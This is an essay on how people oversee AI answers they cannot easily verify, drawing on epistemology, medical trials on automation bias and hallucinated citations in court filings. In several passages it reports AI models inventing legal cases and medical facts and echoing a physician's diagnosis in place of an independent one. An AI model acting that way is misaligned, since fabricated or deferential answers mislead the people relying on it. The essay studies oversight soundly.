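# What replaces the user's own check when AI answers exceed what people can verify

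## The user as the last check on an AI answer

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions in fluent prose, and some of the answers are wrong. Normally, the company that sells the assistant displays a notice that it can make mistakes, the user checks the answers, and the user or a professional whose name goes on the work is responsible for the result. The final check, the last decision to accept or reject an AI answer before someone acts on it, therefore usually falls to the person who asked the question.

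Users can serve as the last check on an AI answer as long as they can tell a good answer from a bad one. AI systems now produce legal analysis, software and mathematics that most users cannot judge, and in some fields specialists struggle as well. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let a weaker overseer supervise a more capable AI system. The supports for the user's check that exist or are under study include citations, signed records of a document's origin, spot checks, AI critics, debates between AI systems, machine-checked proofs, outside tests and audits. Each still requires the user to trust something, but what they have to trust varies with the method.

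Stein's essay *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, which credits several AI tools as co-authors, gives a typical case. An office worker pastes a contract clause into an assistant and asks whether it is enforceable. The assistant returns a confident explanation that cites precedent, with a small notice advising the worker to verify it with a professional. The worker skims the answer and sends an email based on it. The worker does not know what a sound answer about enforceability looks like, and if this one is wrong, nothing on the screen will show it.

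### Three claims in one rule

The rule that a human is the final arbiter of AI output bundles together three claims, and they do not stand or fall together.

One argument for making the user the last check is that the user knows best. This is a factual claim about a particular person and subject, and it is false when the AI knows more about that subject than the person does. If the AI is right more often than the user would be, the user's disagreement is weak evidence of a mistake. A less accurate user may still catch some of the AI's errors if their blind spots differ.

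Another is that a human must be accountable. Someone has to explain the decision, compensate whoever it harmed and, in a licensed profession, risk losing the licence. An AI system can do none of this however much it knows, so the claim survives. What changes is the thing a person can fairly answer for. A lawyer who cannot judge an analysis can still answer for the choice of tool and for the checks that came before signing. (Who pays for mistakes also affects how much anyone spends on catching them.)

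The remaining claim is that only the user knows what they want. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, gives the example of a user who wants a software bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude can voice its concerns but should then attempt the fix the user asked for, because users have a right to decide matters within their own purview. This holds even if Claude knows more about software than the user does. But the claim applies to the user's goals and has little bearing on how to achieve them. A buyer who wants a contract that binds the supplier knows that better than any AI system does, but may have no idea whether clause 7 achieves it.

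Problems arise when people use the second and third claims to support the first. A rule that holds the doctor accountable for a diagnosis easily leads people to assume that the doctor can tell whether the diagnosis is right.

### When checking costs less than answering

The strongest reason for hope about the user's final check is that judging an answer can take far less skill than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 1,022,117 takes a long search by hand. Checking that 1,009 × 1,013 equals that number takes a minute, and the checker doesn't need to know how anyone found the pair. The two factors are a certificate, which is evidence supplied with an answer that someone can check far more easily than they could find the answer.

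In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) call verification easy when people can confirm a result without working out how the machine reached it, and give protein folding and mathematical proof as examples. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with broad human-level ability.) Proof is the better example, since confirming a predicted protein structure can still take laboratory work. They call verification "shaky" when capability runs ahead of anyone's ability to test it. For example, chemists could synthesise the drug thalidomide before biologists could verify its long-term effects.

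Many everyday requests produce answers that come with nothing the user can quickly check. Confirming that a summary of a 200-page report leaves out nothing important means reading the report. Stein describes a hiring manager who has an assistant summarise and rank hundreds of applications. To really check the ranking, the manager would have to read the applications, which is the work they wanted to avoid. After enough rounds of this, the manager also grows less certain what a strong candidate looks like. A check that is quick for one answer also takes a long time for thousands. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, an account of the Catalini paper for the MIT Sloan business school, describes people reviewing AI-written code line by line while the tools generate thousands of lines in minutes. Murray notes that the code often ships anyway.

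### What a reviewer adds

Two kinds of reviewer error matter. A false acceptance is accepting a wrong answer, and a false rejection is rejecting a right one.

Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions and gets 95% of them right, leaving 500 wrong answers. One reviewer catches 16% of the errors and another catches 90%. Each wrongly rejects 5% of the right answers.

| | Catches 16% of errors | Catches 90% of errors |
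|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 9,025 | 9,025 |
| Right answers rejected (false rejections) | 475 | 475 |
| Wrong answers accepted (false acceptances) | 420 | 50 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 80 | 450 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 95.6% | 99.4% |

With no review at all, 95% of the answers acted on would be right. The weak reviewer lifts that by about half a percentage point and throws away 475 good answers to stop 80 bad ones. The strong reviewer cuts the false acceptances from 500 to 50. In terms of odds, the rule is

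$$\text{odds after review} = \text{odds before review} \times \frac{1 - \text{false rejection rate}}{1 - \text{detection rate}}$$

Before review, the odds that an answer is right are 19 to 1. The weak reviewer multiplies them by 0.95/0.84, or about 1.13, and the strong one by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. A reviewer who rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate leaves the odds unchanged and only discards work.

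The result also depends on what happens to the rejected answers. If the weak reviewer replaces all 555 with their own answers, 475 of the replacements, about 86%, must be right just to match the number the model would have got right unchecked. The strong reviewer would need 475 out of 925, or 51%.

These detection rates are illustrative, though researchers have measured actual rates among clinicians. A reviewer's rate also changes over time. Automation bias is the habit of following a machine's advice without enough scrutiny, even when it is wrong. Stein's essay, which summarises earlier research and presents no new data, mentions physicians who changed correct diagnoses after consulting decision-support software and pilots who followed false cockpit alerts against their own instruments. A long run of good advice makes the habit worse, because users learn from experience to see scrutiny as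 a waste of time.

So a better model can lead to worse decisions. Suppose the model improves from 95% to 98% right, but the strong reviewer above becomes less careful and catches 16% of errors instead of 90%. Out of 10,000 answers, the number of wrong answers accepted rises from 50 to 168, and the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 99.4% to 98.2%.

A second reviewer helps only if they notice different things from the first. When two reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, called correlated errors, their agreement proves little. A second reviewer who catches 16% of errors independently of the first would find about 67 of the 420 that the weak reviewer let through, but one who catches only the same 80 errors would find none of them.

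### Relying on people one cannot check

This dependence is not new. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig began by noting how many things he believed without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his stalling car needed its carburettor rebuilt. A layperson may not have done the relevant inquiry, may lack the training or talent to do it, and may be unable to follow the expert's reasons even after hearing them. Hardwig held that such a person can still be rational in believing the expert's claim, but needs good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons for it. The layperson's reasons are evidence that the expert knows what they are talking about, not evidence for the claim itself.

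Hardwig concluded that being rational sometimes means refusing to think for oneself, because someone who insisted on independent judgment about everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. A layperson who asks other experts about the first one is still relying on experts. Laypeople may raise objections, but the expert is better placed to judge whether an objection has any force. Hardwig allowed exceptions where the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues.

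Scientists also rely on work they cannot check themselves. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors that reported detecting 47 rare particle events. About 50 physicists spent some 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the paper's authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in it.

Hardwig's argument applies to AI only in part. In his account, a layperson has reason to believe that the expert carried out the inquiry that would supply the evidence, and the chain of deference must end with someone who has that evidence. A chatbot's answer may rest on a search of the relevant cases, or it may be a plausible continuation of the question with no inquiry behind it, and the text can look the same either way.

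In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) listed five kinds of evidence a novice might use to decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust: the arguments each expert gives, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past track records. Some of these work less well than others when the source is an AI system.

Arguments are a poor basis for a user's check. Goldman conceded that a novice usually cannot assess an expert's premises, and suggested watching how the argument goes instead. If one side keeps rebutting the other and is never rebutted in return, that is some sign of superior expertise. He considered quick, smooth delivery a much poorer sign, because coaching can produce it. It is an even worse sign with a language model, which is fluent whether its answer is right or wrong.

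Agreement among sources works only under a condition that Goldman set out in the language of probability. Let H be the claim, X the event that the first source endorses it, and Y the event that the second does. After hearing the first source, the novice should multiply the odds on H by

$$\frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

on hearing the second agree. The numerator is the chance that the second source goes along with the first when the claim is true, and the denominator is the same chance when it is false. If the second source repeats the first 80% of the time either way, the ratio is 1 and its agreement adds nothing. Goldman's vivid case is a guru with slavish followers: a thousand of them are worth no more than the guru. If the second source instead goes along with 80% of the first one's true claims and only 20% of its false ones, the ratio is 4, and odds of 19 to 1 become 76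 to 1. Two AI models with similar training may sit closer to the guru and follower than to two independent witnesses. Where one of them has reached the answer by a separate route, such as running a calculation, agreement regains some value.

Published test results are the AI counterpart of credentials, but a high score on one set of questions is weaker evidence about the next question than a diploma would be. A person who qualifies as a tax lawyer has shown a competence that usually carries over to the next tax question. AI performance is less consistent. Catalini and colleagues cite a field experiment with consultants by Dell'Acqua and others, who called this pattern a "jagged" frontier. Users could not reliably tell the tasks that AI did well from similar ones where it failed.

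Users can still check for interests that might bias an answer, at least those of the company behind the system. Goldman cited a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. In the case of AI, Askell and colleagues state openly that Claude is central to Anthropic's commercial success. Any biases the model acquired in training are much harder for an outsider to see.

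Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the novice's best evidence. He argued that novices can score some past answers themselves, because many questions are hard only in advance. Few people in 2001 could say whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on a given date in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to look up and check. Similarly, a car owner can check a mechanic's advice by seeing whether the car starts. Track records may work better for AI than for people, since one model answers huge numbers of questions and an outside body can score a large sample. However, the record has to cover similar questions and the same version of the model. A user's private impression is a poor substitute, because the user counts every unnoticed error as a success.

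### Two statements from 2026

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, takes a position close to Hardwig's. Askell and colleagues want people to be able to depend on AI as they depend on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, "even if we can't easily verify" the information. They require that the source be reliable and that people's trust be "suitably sensitive to this reliability", meaning that it would fall if the source became less reliable. Trust that meets the second condition is warranted.

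This test is demanding, as the two reviewers show. If the model's accuracy fell overnight from 95% to 90%, the reviewer who catches 16% of errors would go from rejecting 5.6% of answers to rejecting 6.1%, a change that few people would notice. The strong reviewer's rejections would jump from 9.3% to 13.5%. A weak reviewer's own experience therefore gives little warning, and for that person's trust to be warranted, the warning has to come from somewhere else. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that healthy dependence needs a particular sort of "epistemic ecosystem". They ask Claude to help cultivate one but do not specify its parts. Their document also describes what one company intends, and they warn in the preface that Claude may not always live up to it.

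Catalini and colleagues, writing a month later, are less hopeful about where the incentives lead. They treat automation and verification as two costs, each of which varies from task to task:

$$\text{cost to automate} = \frac{\text{complexity of the task}}{\text{computing power} \times \text{available knowledge}}$$

$$\text{cost to verify} = \text{expert's wage} \times \frac{\text{feedback latency}}{\text{expert's experience}}$$

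Firms automate a task when doing so costs less than a human wage. People can afford to check the result when checking costs less than the most anyone is willing to pay for it. The cost of automation falls quickly because computing power and knowledge keep growing, but human time and experience limit how far the cost of checking can fall. That cost may even rise with expertise, because if wages rise faster than experience, the best checkers cost more per task despite working faster.

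Catalini and colleagues define the Measurability Gap as the share of tasks that machines can do affordably minus the share that people can affordably verify. Tasks that are cheap to automate and affordable to verify form a "safe industrial" zone. Those that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify form a "runaway risk" zone, where firms have reason to deploy AI unchecked. In the other two zones, automation does not yet pay. The gap understates the share of tasks in the runaway zone when people can affordably verify some tasks that machines cannot yet do affordably, because it subtracts those tasks too. If machines could affordably do 60% of tasks and people could affordably verify 50%, with 40% in both groups, the gap would be 10 percentage points, but 20% of all tasks would be in the runaway zone.

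Catalini and colleagues expect the gap between what AI can produce and what people can verify to widen, partly because automation reduces the number of people who learn to check the work. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, and firms automate junior work first. As early evidence, they cite a study that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Having one AI system check another seems to make verification easier, but if the two share blind spots, the second is likely to miss the first one's errors and give users false confidence in the answer.

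The model is theoretical, and its equations encode assumptions about what drives each cost, not measurements of either. It only sketches the case of AI checking AI, with the full formal version still to come. Much of the model's argument depends on the assumption that verification cost rises in proportion to feedback latency, because a checker stays responsible for an error until it surfaces. A compiler reports some programming errors within milliseconds, while the result of a venture-capital investment takes years to learn, however quickly an AI system wrote the recommendation. Better monitoring tools or a cheap certificate would shorten the wait, and the model allows for both, so the gap need not widen in every field.

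## Patients and physicians checking medical answers

In medicine, researchers can measure fairly directly how well users check an AI model's answers. They write a case with a known answer, give it to someone who can consult a model, and count the mistakes that get through. They have done this with members of the public, medical students and practising doctors.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

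Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might point to. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice. The researchers assigned them at random to one of three large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

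The models did well when the researchers gave them the full scenario and asked the questions directly. People using the same models did badly.

| | Model alone names a relevant condition | A relevant condition comes up in the chat | User's final answer names one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

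The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average. Their users did so in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group, and both groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

In a random sample of 30 transcripts, Bean and colleagues found that 16 users had opened the conversation with only part of the relevant information. Seven of those 16 mentioned more symptoms later. Some users asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed what the model considered. The models also made errors. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark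 room.

The second, larger loss happened at the final check. A relevant condition came up in about two-thirds of the chats but in fewer than 35% of the final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, while users listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. If users chose only from the models' suggestions, their judgment multiplied the odds that a condition was correct by about 1.2, close to the 1.13 for the weak reviewer in the previous section. This comparison is rough because users could add their own conditions. The scoring also favoured longer lists, since one match was enough, so part of the gap between chats and final answers comes from users listing fewer conditions than the models suggested.

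How users decided what to believe is less clear, but a few gave reasons. One said the AI "seemed pretty confident", the kind of cue that Goldman warned novices about. Another withheld a piece of information and later used it to test the model's suggestions, a real check that required no medical training.

A chatbot's score on a medical exam is also a poor substitute for checking its answers, because it doesn't measure how well people do when they use the chatbot. Bean and colleagues tested the models on medical exam questions about the same conditions, and scores above 80% sometimes went with user results below 20%. Replacing the human participants with AI-simulated patients did not help much. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on each scenario showed no relationship to those of real people.

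The physician Helen Salisbury, writing in BMJ Future Health (2026), objected to the researchers' asking why humans fail when they interact with these tools. She questioned whether it was the humans who had failed. Her objection is fair, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter, and doctors interview them for that reason. A model that asked better questions might recover much of the first loss. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that a framework for clinicians' tools raised the rate at which one model asked a suitable clarifying question from under 8% to 97%, and another's from zero to about 74%. Better questions would help less with the second loss, where the right condition was already on the screen.

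Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models they tested are now old. Newer models have more medical knowledge and may well generate better questions for users. But the researchers thought better test scores might not carry over to real users, and their own comparison with exam questions supports this. Their participants were also paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, and people in real pain may describe their symptoms more fully or may panic.

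### When the explanation is the evidence

One way to help users check an answer is to show them the reasoning behind it. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes a study of this idea led by Orson Xu and published in Nature Medicine in August 2026. Nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained itself in plain language. The explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong.

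Whether such explanations help on balance therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If both figures are changes from the same baseline, the gains outweigh the losses once the AI is right more than about 62% of the time (21 divided by 34). Most people would accept that trade-off from a model that is right 95% of the time. But the explanations make users follow the AI more closely without helping them tell good answers from bad ones, so users' results depend more on the AI's.

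According to Xu, an expert can compare an explanation with what they already know, while someone with less experience treats the explanation as part of the evidence. Medical students fell in between, deferring to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found an even less favourable pattern among 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations reduced the students' accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

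### Physicians given wrong advice

The experienced physicians in the Columbia study stayed accurate when the AI was wrong, even when it gave a convincing rationale, but wrong AI ratings made radiologists in an earlier experiment much less accurate. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) describes that experiment, in which Dratsch and others had 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of which carried a deliberately wrong AI rating. When the AI's rating was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and, less steeply, from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

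*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published by Qazi and colleagues in NEJM AI in April 2026, reports a trial of whether doctors who had studied the weaknesses of AI would do better. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o alongside the usual medical references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from.

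The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. Accuracy on the physician's first-choice diagnosis alone was 90.5% with error-free advice and 76.1% with the planted errors.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the physicians did as well as the control group on the three cases without errors, they scored about 62% on the other three, on either measure. So they usually reached the right diagnosis despite wrong advice rather than simply copying the AI, though they did so far less often than colleagues with correct advice. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who did was presumably larger than the averages suggest.

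Qazi and colleagues established that automation bias persists after 20 hours of training. Their trial could not show whether the training reduced that bias, because every participant had been trained. Untrained physicians might also have scored 73%, or they might have scored 60%. The trial therefore does not support the claim in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), an article by a physician who writes about AI in medicine, that the training made no difference to automation bias.

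In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a different doubt, about whether the harm is specific to AI. They argued that wrong information from any source harms reasoning, and that a doctor who gets a misleading referral letter or a bad tip from a colleague will also do worse. An experiment by Gaube and others, which Roy and colleagues summarise, supports them. All the advice in it came from people, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced clinicians' accuracy by about as much whichever label it carried. Roy and colleagues expected the source to make just as little difference to AI models, but their results differed by source. In a pilot with 20 radiology questions, the strongest model they tested abandoned a correct answer in 10 of 13 cases after reading a false finding attributed to a radiologist, but in only 1 of 13 when the same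 finding came from a software tool. The model also received the two versions in different ways, so the label may not explain the gap.

The trial's design strengthens this objection because Qazi and colleagues had no group working without AI. A physician who scored 73.3% with partly wrong advice may have done worse than they would have alone, or may only have missed the help that the control group got. "Automation bias" fits the first case better. The distinction matters less when deciding whether a physician's review will stop AI errors. Doctors may be just as likely to accept a colleague's errors, but hospitals don't usually rely on them to catch every mistake in thousands of pages that a colleague produced overnight.

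### Errors that nobody planted

Trials with planted errors show how people respond to wrong advice when researchers set the error rate. Ordinary review is duller, since the reviewer has to find a few errors in text that is mostly fine.

In a study published in npj Digital Medicine in September 2026, junior clinicians reviewed medical information that GPT-4o had generated for simulated encounters. Ashoo reports that they caught 15.8% of the hallucinations, meaning statements that the model had made up or got wrong, and that 13% of the clinicians caught none. Detection did not improve as the clinical stakes rose. The 15.8% rate is almost exactly that of the weak reviewer in the previous section, who barely improved on no review. Senior doctors may do better, and Ashoo cautions against extending the result to them.

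A trial in real care found that how often clinicians catch AI errors depends heavily on the kind of error. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) compares ordinary discharge papers at a children's emergency department with ones that an AI model drafted and a clinician then reviewed. The clinicians edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts before signing them. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements that the model had added, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly.

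This is probably because someone who has just seen the patient notices a claim with no basis in the visit, whereas a wrongly expanded abbreviation reads like normal medical prose and has to be checked against the original note. The trial's assessors considered none of the discrepancies in the final physician-facing records seriously consequential, so the missed errors were mostly small, but they persisted. A hospital might count edits to confirm that doctors are paying attention, and here the count would have suggested that they were diligent even though these errors remained.

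*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of primary care in Africa, found hallucinated content in 50 of 1,469 AI responses, or 3.4%. In 14 of the 50, the model had misidentified a drug or misread an acronym. In one case, a doctor's note used "FGC" for "fair general condition", and the model read it as female genital circumcision.

That 3.4% is far below the 50% in the affected group of Qazi's trial. A clinician who reads 30 such responses will see about one with a hallucination. If reviewers caught errors at the junior clinicians' rate, they would find 8 of the 50 and miss the other 42. The low rate is good for patients, but it gives reviewers little practice at finding errors.

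### Whether a physician still adds accuracy

Physicians' failure to notice errors would matter less if they improved answers in other ways. In Everett, Bunning and colleagues' *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), 70 US physicians worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate. One group saw the AI's opinion before forming their own. The other group answered first, using conventional resources such as search engines and medical databases, then consulted the AI and could revise their answers. In both groups, the AI could show where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and comment on each diagnosis.

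| | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The AI clearly helped the physicians, but it is much less clear that they improved on what it could do alone. The AI alone had the highest average score of any group, with a median of about 90%, though its lead over the physicians who used it was not statistically significant. In an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, physicians using an unmodified model did no better than physicians without it, and worse than the model alone. The collaborative design therefore seems to have brought physicians most of the way up to the AI's level, but not above it.

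In the second-opinion group, the researchers could compare each physician's answers before and after seeing the AI's. Scores on the final diagnosis and next steps, which would decide a patient's care, rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Nearly all the drops were one point out of four, while some of the gains were three or four points. Part of the improvement may have come from looking at the case a second time, which no physician did without the AI.

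Similarly, Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone. One reason it gives is algorithm aversion, a tendency, strongest among highly trained experts, to override a machine's advice even after learning that the machine is more accurate. The previous section called this false rejection, and a physician who distrusts all of the AI's advice can end up with a score similar to that of one who trusts all of it.

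OpenAI tested the same question in 2025 with HealthBench, a set of health conversations that it grades against criteria written by physicians. It showed physicians answers from its models and asked them to write better ones. By those criteria, the physicians improved on answers from GPT-4o and o1-preview, which dated from 2024, but not on answers from o3 and GPT-4.1, released about eight months later, in April 2025.

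Stronger models have followed. In April 2026 OpenAI published a harder test, HealthBench Professional. Physicians answered questions in their own specialty with unlimited time and web access, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians*. They scored 43.7. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 outside it, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8, and xAI's Grok 4.2 scored 36.1. About a third of the examples came from doctors who had tried to make the models fail, so the selection did not favour AI. The grading may have, because it rewards thorough written answers and doctors don't normally write essays for their patients. OpenAI says in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* that GPT-5.5 Instant,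 which it gave to free users in May 2026, performs about as well on health questions as its best models of the time. In October, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems on writing second opinions for difficult cases in *AI Consilium*, and GPT-5.6 Sol came first.

These scores come from written cases, with the history taken, the examination done and the test results attached, so they don't show that AI can do without a physician. Everett and colleagues note that real physicians have to gather this information, and that their trial assumed it had been gathered. In Bean's study, the same models that named a relevant condition 95% of the time did so much less often when laypeople supplied the facts. A physician may add little by grading the AI's answer but a great deal by making sure that it is answering the right question.

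### Who should go first

Changing the order in which the physician and the AI give their opinions is the easiest remedy, but the evidence on which order is better seems to conflict. In the Columbia study, seeing the AI's answer first made people, including physicians, defer to it more. Columbia DBMI concludes that doctors should think for themselves before looking at the AI's answer. Yet in the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second.

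Both results make sense if seeing the AI's answer first mainly makes physicians defer to it more. Everett's AI was better than the physicians on average, and the researchers planted no errors in its advice, so deferring to it helped. Deferring would not have helped in the cases where Qazi's group planted errors. A hospital that makes doctors commit to an answer before seeing the AI's gives up some average accuracy, at least with a strong model, for a better chance of catching the model's mistakes. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad those mistakes are, which an average score doesn't measure.

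When the physician answered first and included that answer with the case, the AI tended to repeat it. In a sample of cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. Telling the model to disregard the physician's view did not reliably prevent this. A physician learns very little from such agreement, for the same reason that Goldman's novice learns nothing from the agreement of a guru's followers. A simple fix is for the physician to write down a diagnosis, give the AI the case without it, and only then compare the two answers.

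Another remedy is for the system to report how confident it is. Everett and colleagues suggest that physician and AI could each state a confidence level, and Xu wants health chatbots to be able to tell users not to rely heavily on an answer. This would direct limited attention to the answers most likely to be wrong. It works only if the model's confidence falls when its accuracy does, and it could make confident errors more harmful by discouraging readers from checking them.

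### Holding the physician responsible

In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline doctors in the US, published a policy on AI in clinical practice. It makes the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any resulting harm. As Ashoo notes, the policy accepts that a physician may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation. The physician must still interpret the output and be able to justify the decision.

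Ashoo divides checking an AI's answer into three steps. The doctor has to confirm that the sources exist and contain what the AI attributes to them, that the AI has interpreted them correctly, and that its conclusion follows from the evidence as a whole and suits this patient. Looking up a source is quick, but the last step can amount to redoing the work, and Ashoo wonders why anyone would use the AI at all in that case. In practice, a busy doctor will do the first step on some days and skip the other two.

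Blaming that doctor for a missed error is hard to defend if most colleagues would have missed it too. Malpractice law ordinarily compares a doctor with a reasonably competent peer, and if that peer catches only about one hallucination in six, the standard is low. A patient harmed by a missed hallucination might then find that the responsible physician had met the profession's standard. The 15.8% comes from junior clinicians in a simulation, so it should not be used in court as it stands, but the radiologists' results suggest that seniority would not remove the difficulty.

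The more practical defence of the rule is that people take more care when they are answerable, but that may not hold here. The junior clinicians did not catch more errors when the stakes for the patient were higher, so the threat of a disciplinary hearing may not make them more careful either. The patients were simulated, so this is suggestive at best. Fear of blame can also lead doctors to override advice that is better than their own judgment. With an AI that scores 87% against the physician's 75%, that would harm patients too, and probably nobody would trace the harm to the rule.

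Holding physicians responsible works better when it covers things they can control, such as their choice of tool. In *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information*, reviewers found factual errors in none of 24 answers from GPT-5.4 Thinking and in 9 of 24 from DeepSeek-V3.2. The sample is small and covers one disease, but a doctor who chose GPT-5.4 Thinking over DeepSeek-V3.2 would have avoided more errors than most reviewers catch. Physicians can also be held responsible for the facts they give the system and for forming their own view before reading its answer.

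No single doctor reads enough of the AI's drafts to notice that it keeps expanding the same abbreviations wrongly. The hospital and the vendor have all the drafts, and could set the software to leave those abbreviations unexpanded. Yesil argues that hospitals should compare the unedited drafts with the records that doctors finally sign, to measure what reviewers miss as well as what they change.

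## Citations in court filings and research reports

Ashoo's routine for checking a medical answer starts with looking up its sources. Many AI products now attach links or references to their answers. This should make checking easier, because the reader can compare the answer with a text the AI did not write. A careful reader would make three increasingly difficult checks: whether each source exists, whether it supports the sentence citing it, and whether the report's conclusions follow from all the sources together.

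### Whether the source exists

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York personal injury suit against an airline, the plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers and the judge could not find them in any legal database. When the judge ordered the plaintiff's lawyers to produce the decisions, one lawyer filed copies that were also AI-generated. In June 2023 the court found that two lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

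Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of similar cases. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. The latest figures may rise, since some decisions probably reach the database late.

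Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give some reason to doubt this. They had eight generations of free ChatGPT models draft legal documents, then looked up the more than 8,000 cases the models cited. About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were invented or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% for the GPT-4o models of mid-2024 but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, so later models could still explain the decline. Lawyers may also have become more careful.

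Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few where AI use remained unconfirmed. It does not include fake cases that nobody looked up.

Of the 1,492 US cases in the database in October 2026, Vaquill counted 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The database records a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyers' cases. It gives a dollar amount in 158, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204, though these amounts include both fines and the other side's legal fees. Courts have also suspended lawyers and barred them from cases. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes an order in which the judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals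 court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

This check works well in court for three reasons. First, anyone with a good legal database can look up a case in a minute or two without understanding the argument, although the lookup shows only that the case exists. Second, the other side has a reason to look, since a fake case ruins the credibility of the lawyer who cited it. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that opposing counsel often point out the fakes and that judges sometimes discover them. Third, a named lawyer answers for the filing. Holding that lawyer responsible is easier to defend than blaming a doctor for a subtle error that most colleagues would have missed, because any lawyer can confirm that a case exists.

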